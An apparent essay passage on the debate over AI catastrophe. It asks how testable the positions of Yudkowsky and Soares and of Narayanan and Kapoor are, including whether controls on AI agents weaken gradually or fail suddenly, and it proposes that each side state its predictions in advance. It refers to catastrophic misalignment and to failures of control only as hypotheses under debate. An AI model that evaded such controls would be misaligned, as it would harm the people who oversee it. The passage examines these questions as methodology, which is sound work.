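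The experiment with two models and two levels of control would also be most informative in the middle range. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect controls to weaken gradually across that range, others can check that prediction. If they expect controls to look fine until they suddenly fail, the charge of unfalsifiability is much stronger, though the prediction could still be true. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of their book for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus likewise presents the argument as depending on open questions.

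Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar charge. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 and say that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get them to commit to a date for transformative AI. It says it had to guess that they meant something like 50 to 100 years, based on an analogy with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. Because their framework advises people to control AI, its defenders can also explain any failure of control by saying that people didn't follow the advice.

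They answer that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview, and that they are concrete where they think they can be. Their record is a better answer. Within a year they went from writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" to calling it an unsolved problem, so evidence changed their minds about something important, although they kept the framework. They could meet the remaining objection by stating, before the next incident, which controls they consider sufficient for a given kind of agent, so that nobody could add a missing one afterwards.

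Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the other side's claim as testable. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees that better evidence is needed but objects to waiting for it. It cites a column from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who thought the new coronavirus would spread exponentially with people who thought very bad outcomes unlikely but couldn't say exactly why. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the easiest precautions were no longer available. This argument is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't make either account more likely to be true.

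Faulty memory is another obstacle to a fair verdict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts believed they had given higher probabilities to what later happened than they actually had. If the two camps wait until after a test to state their predictions, both may sincerely remember having been right. The signatories of the joint statement said in November 2025 that they were working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures. These metrics would be most useful if each side predicted their values before a laboratory tested its next model.
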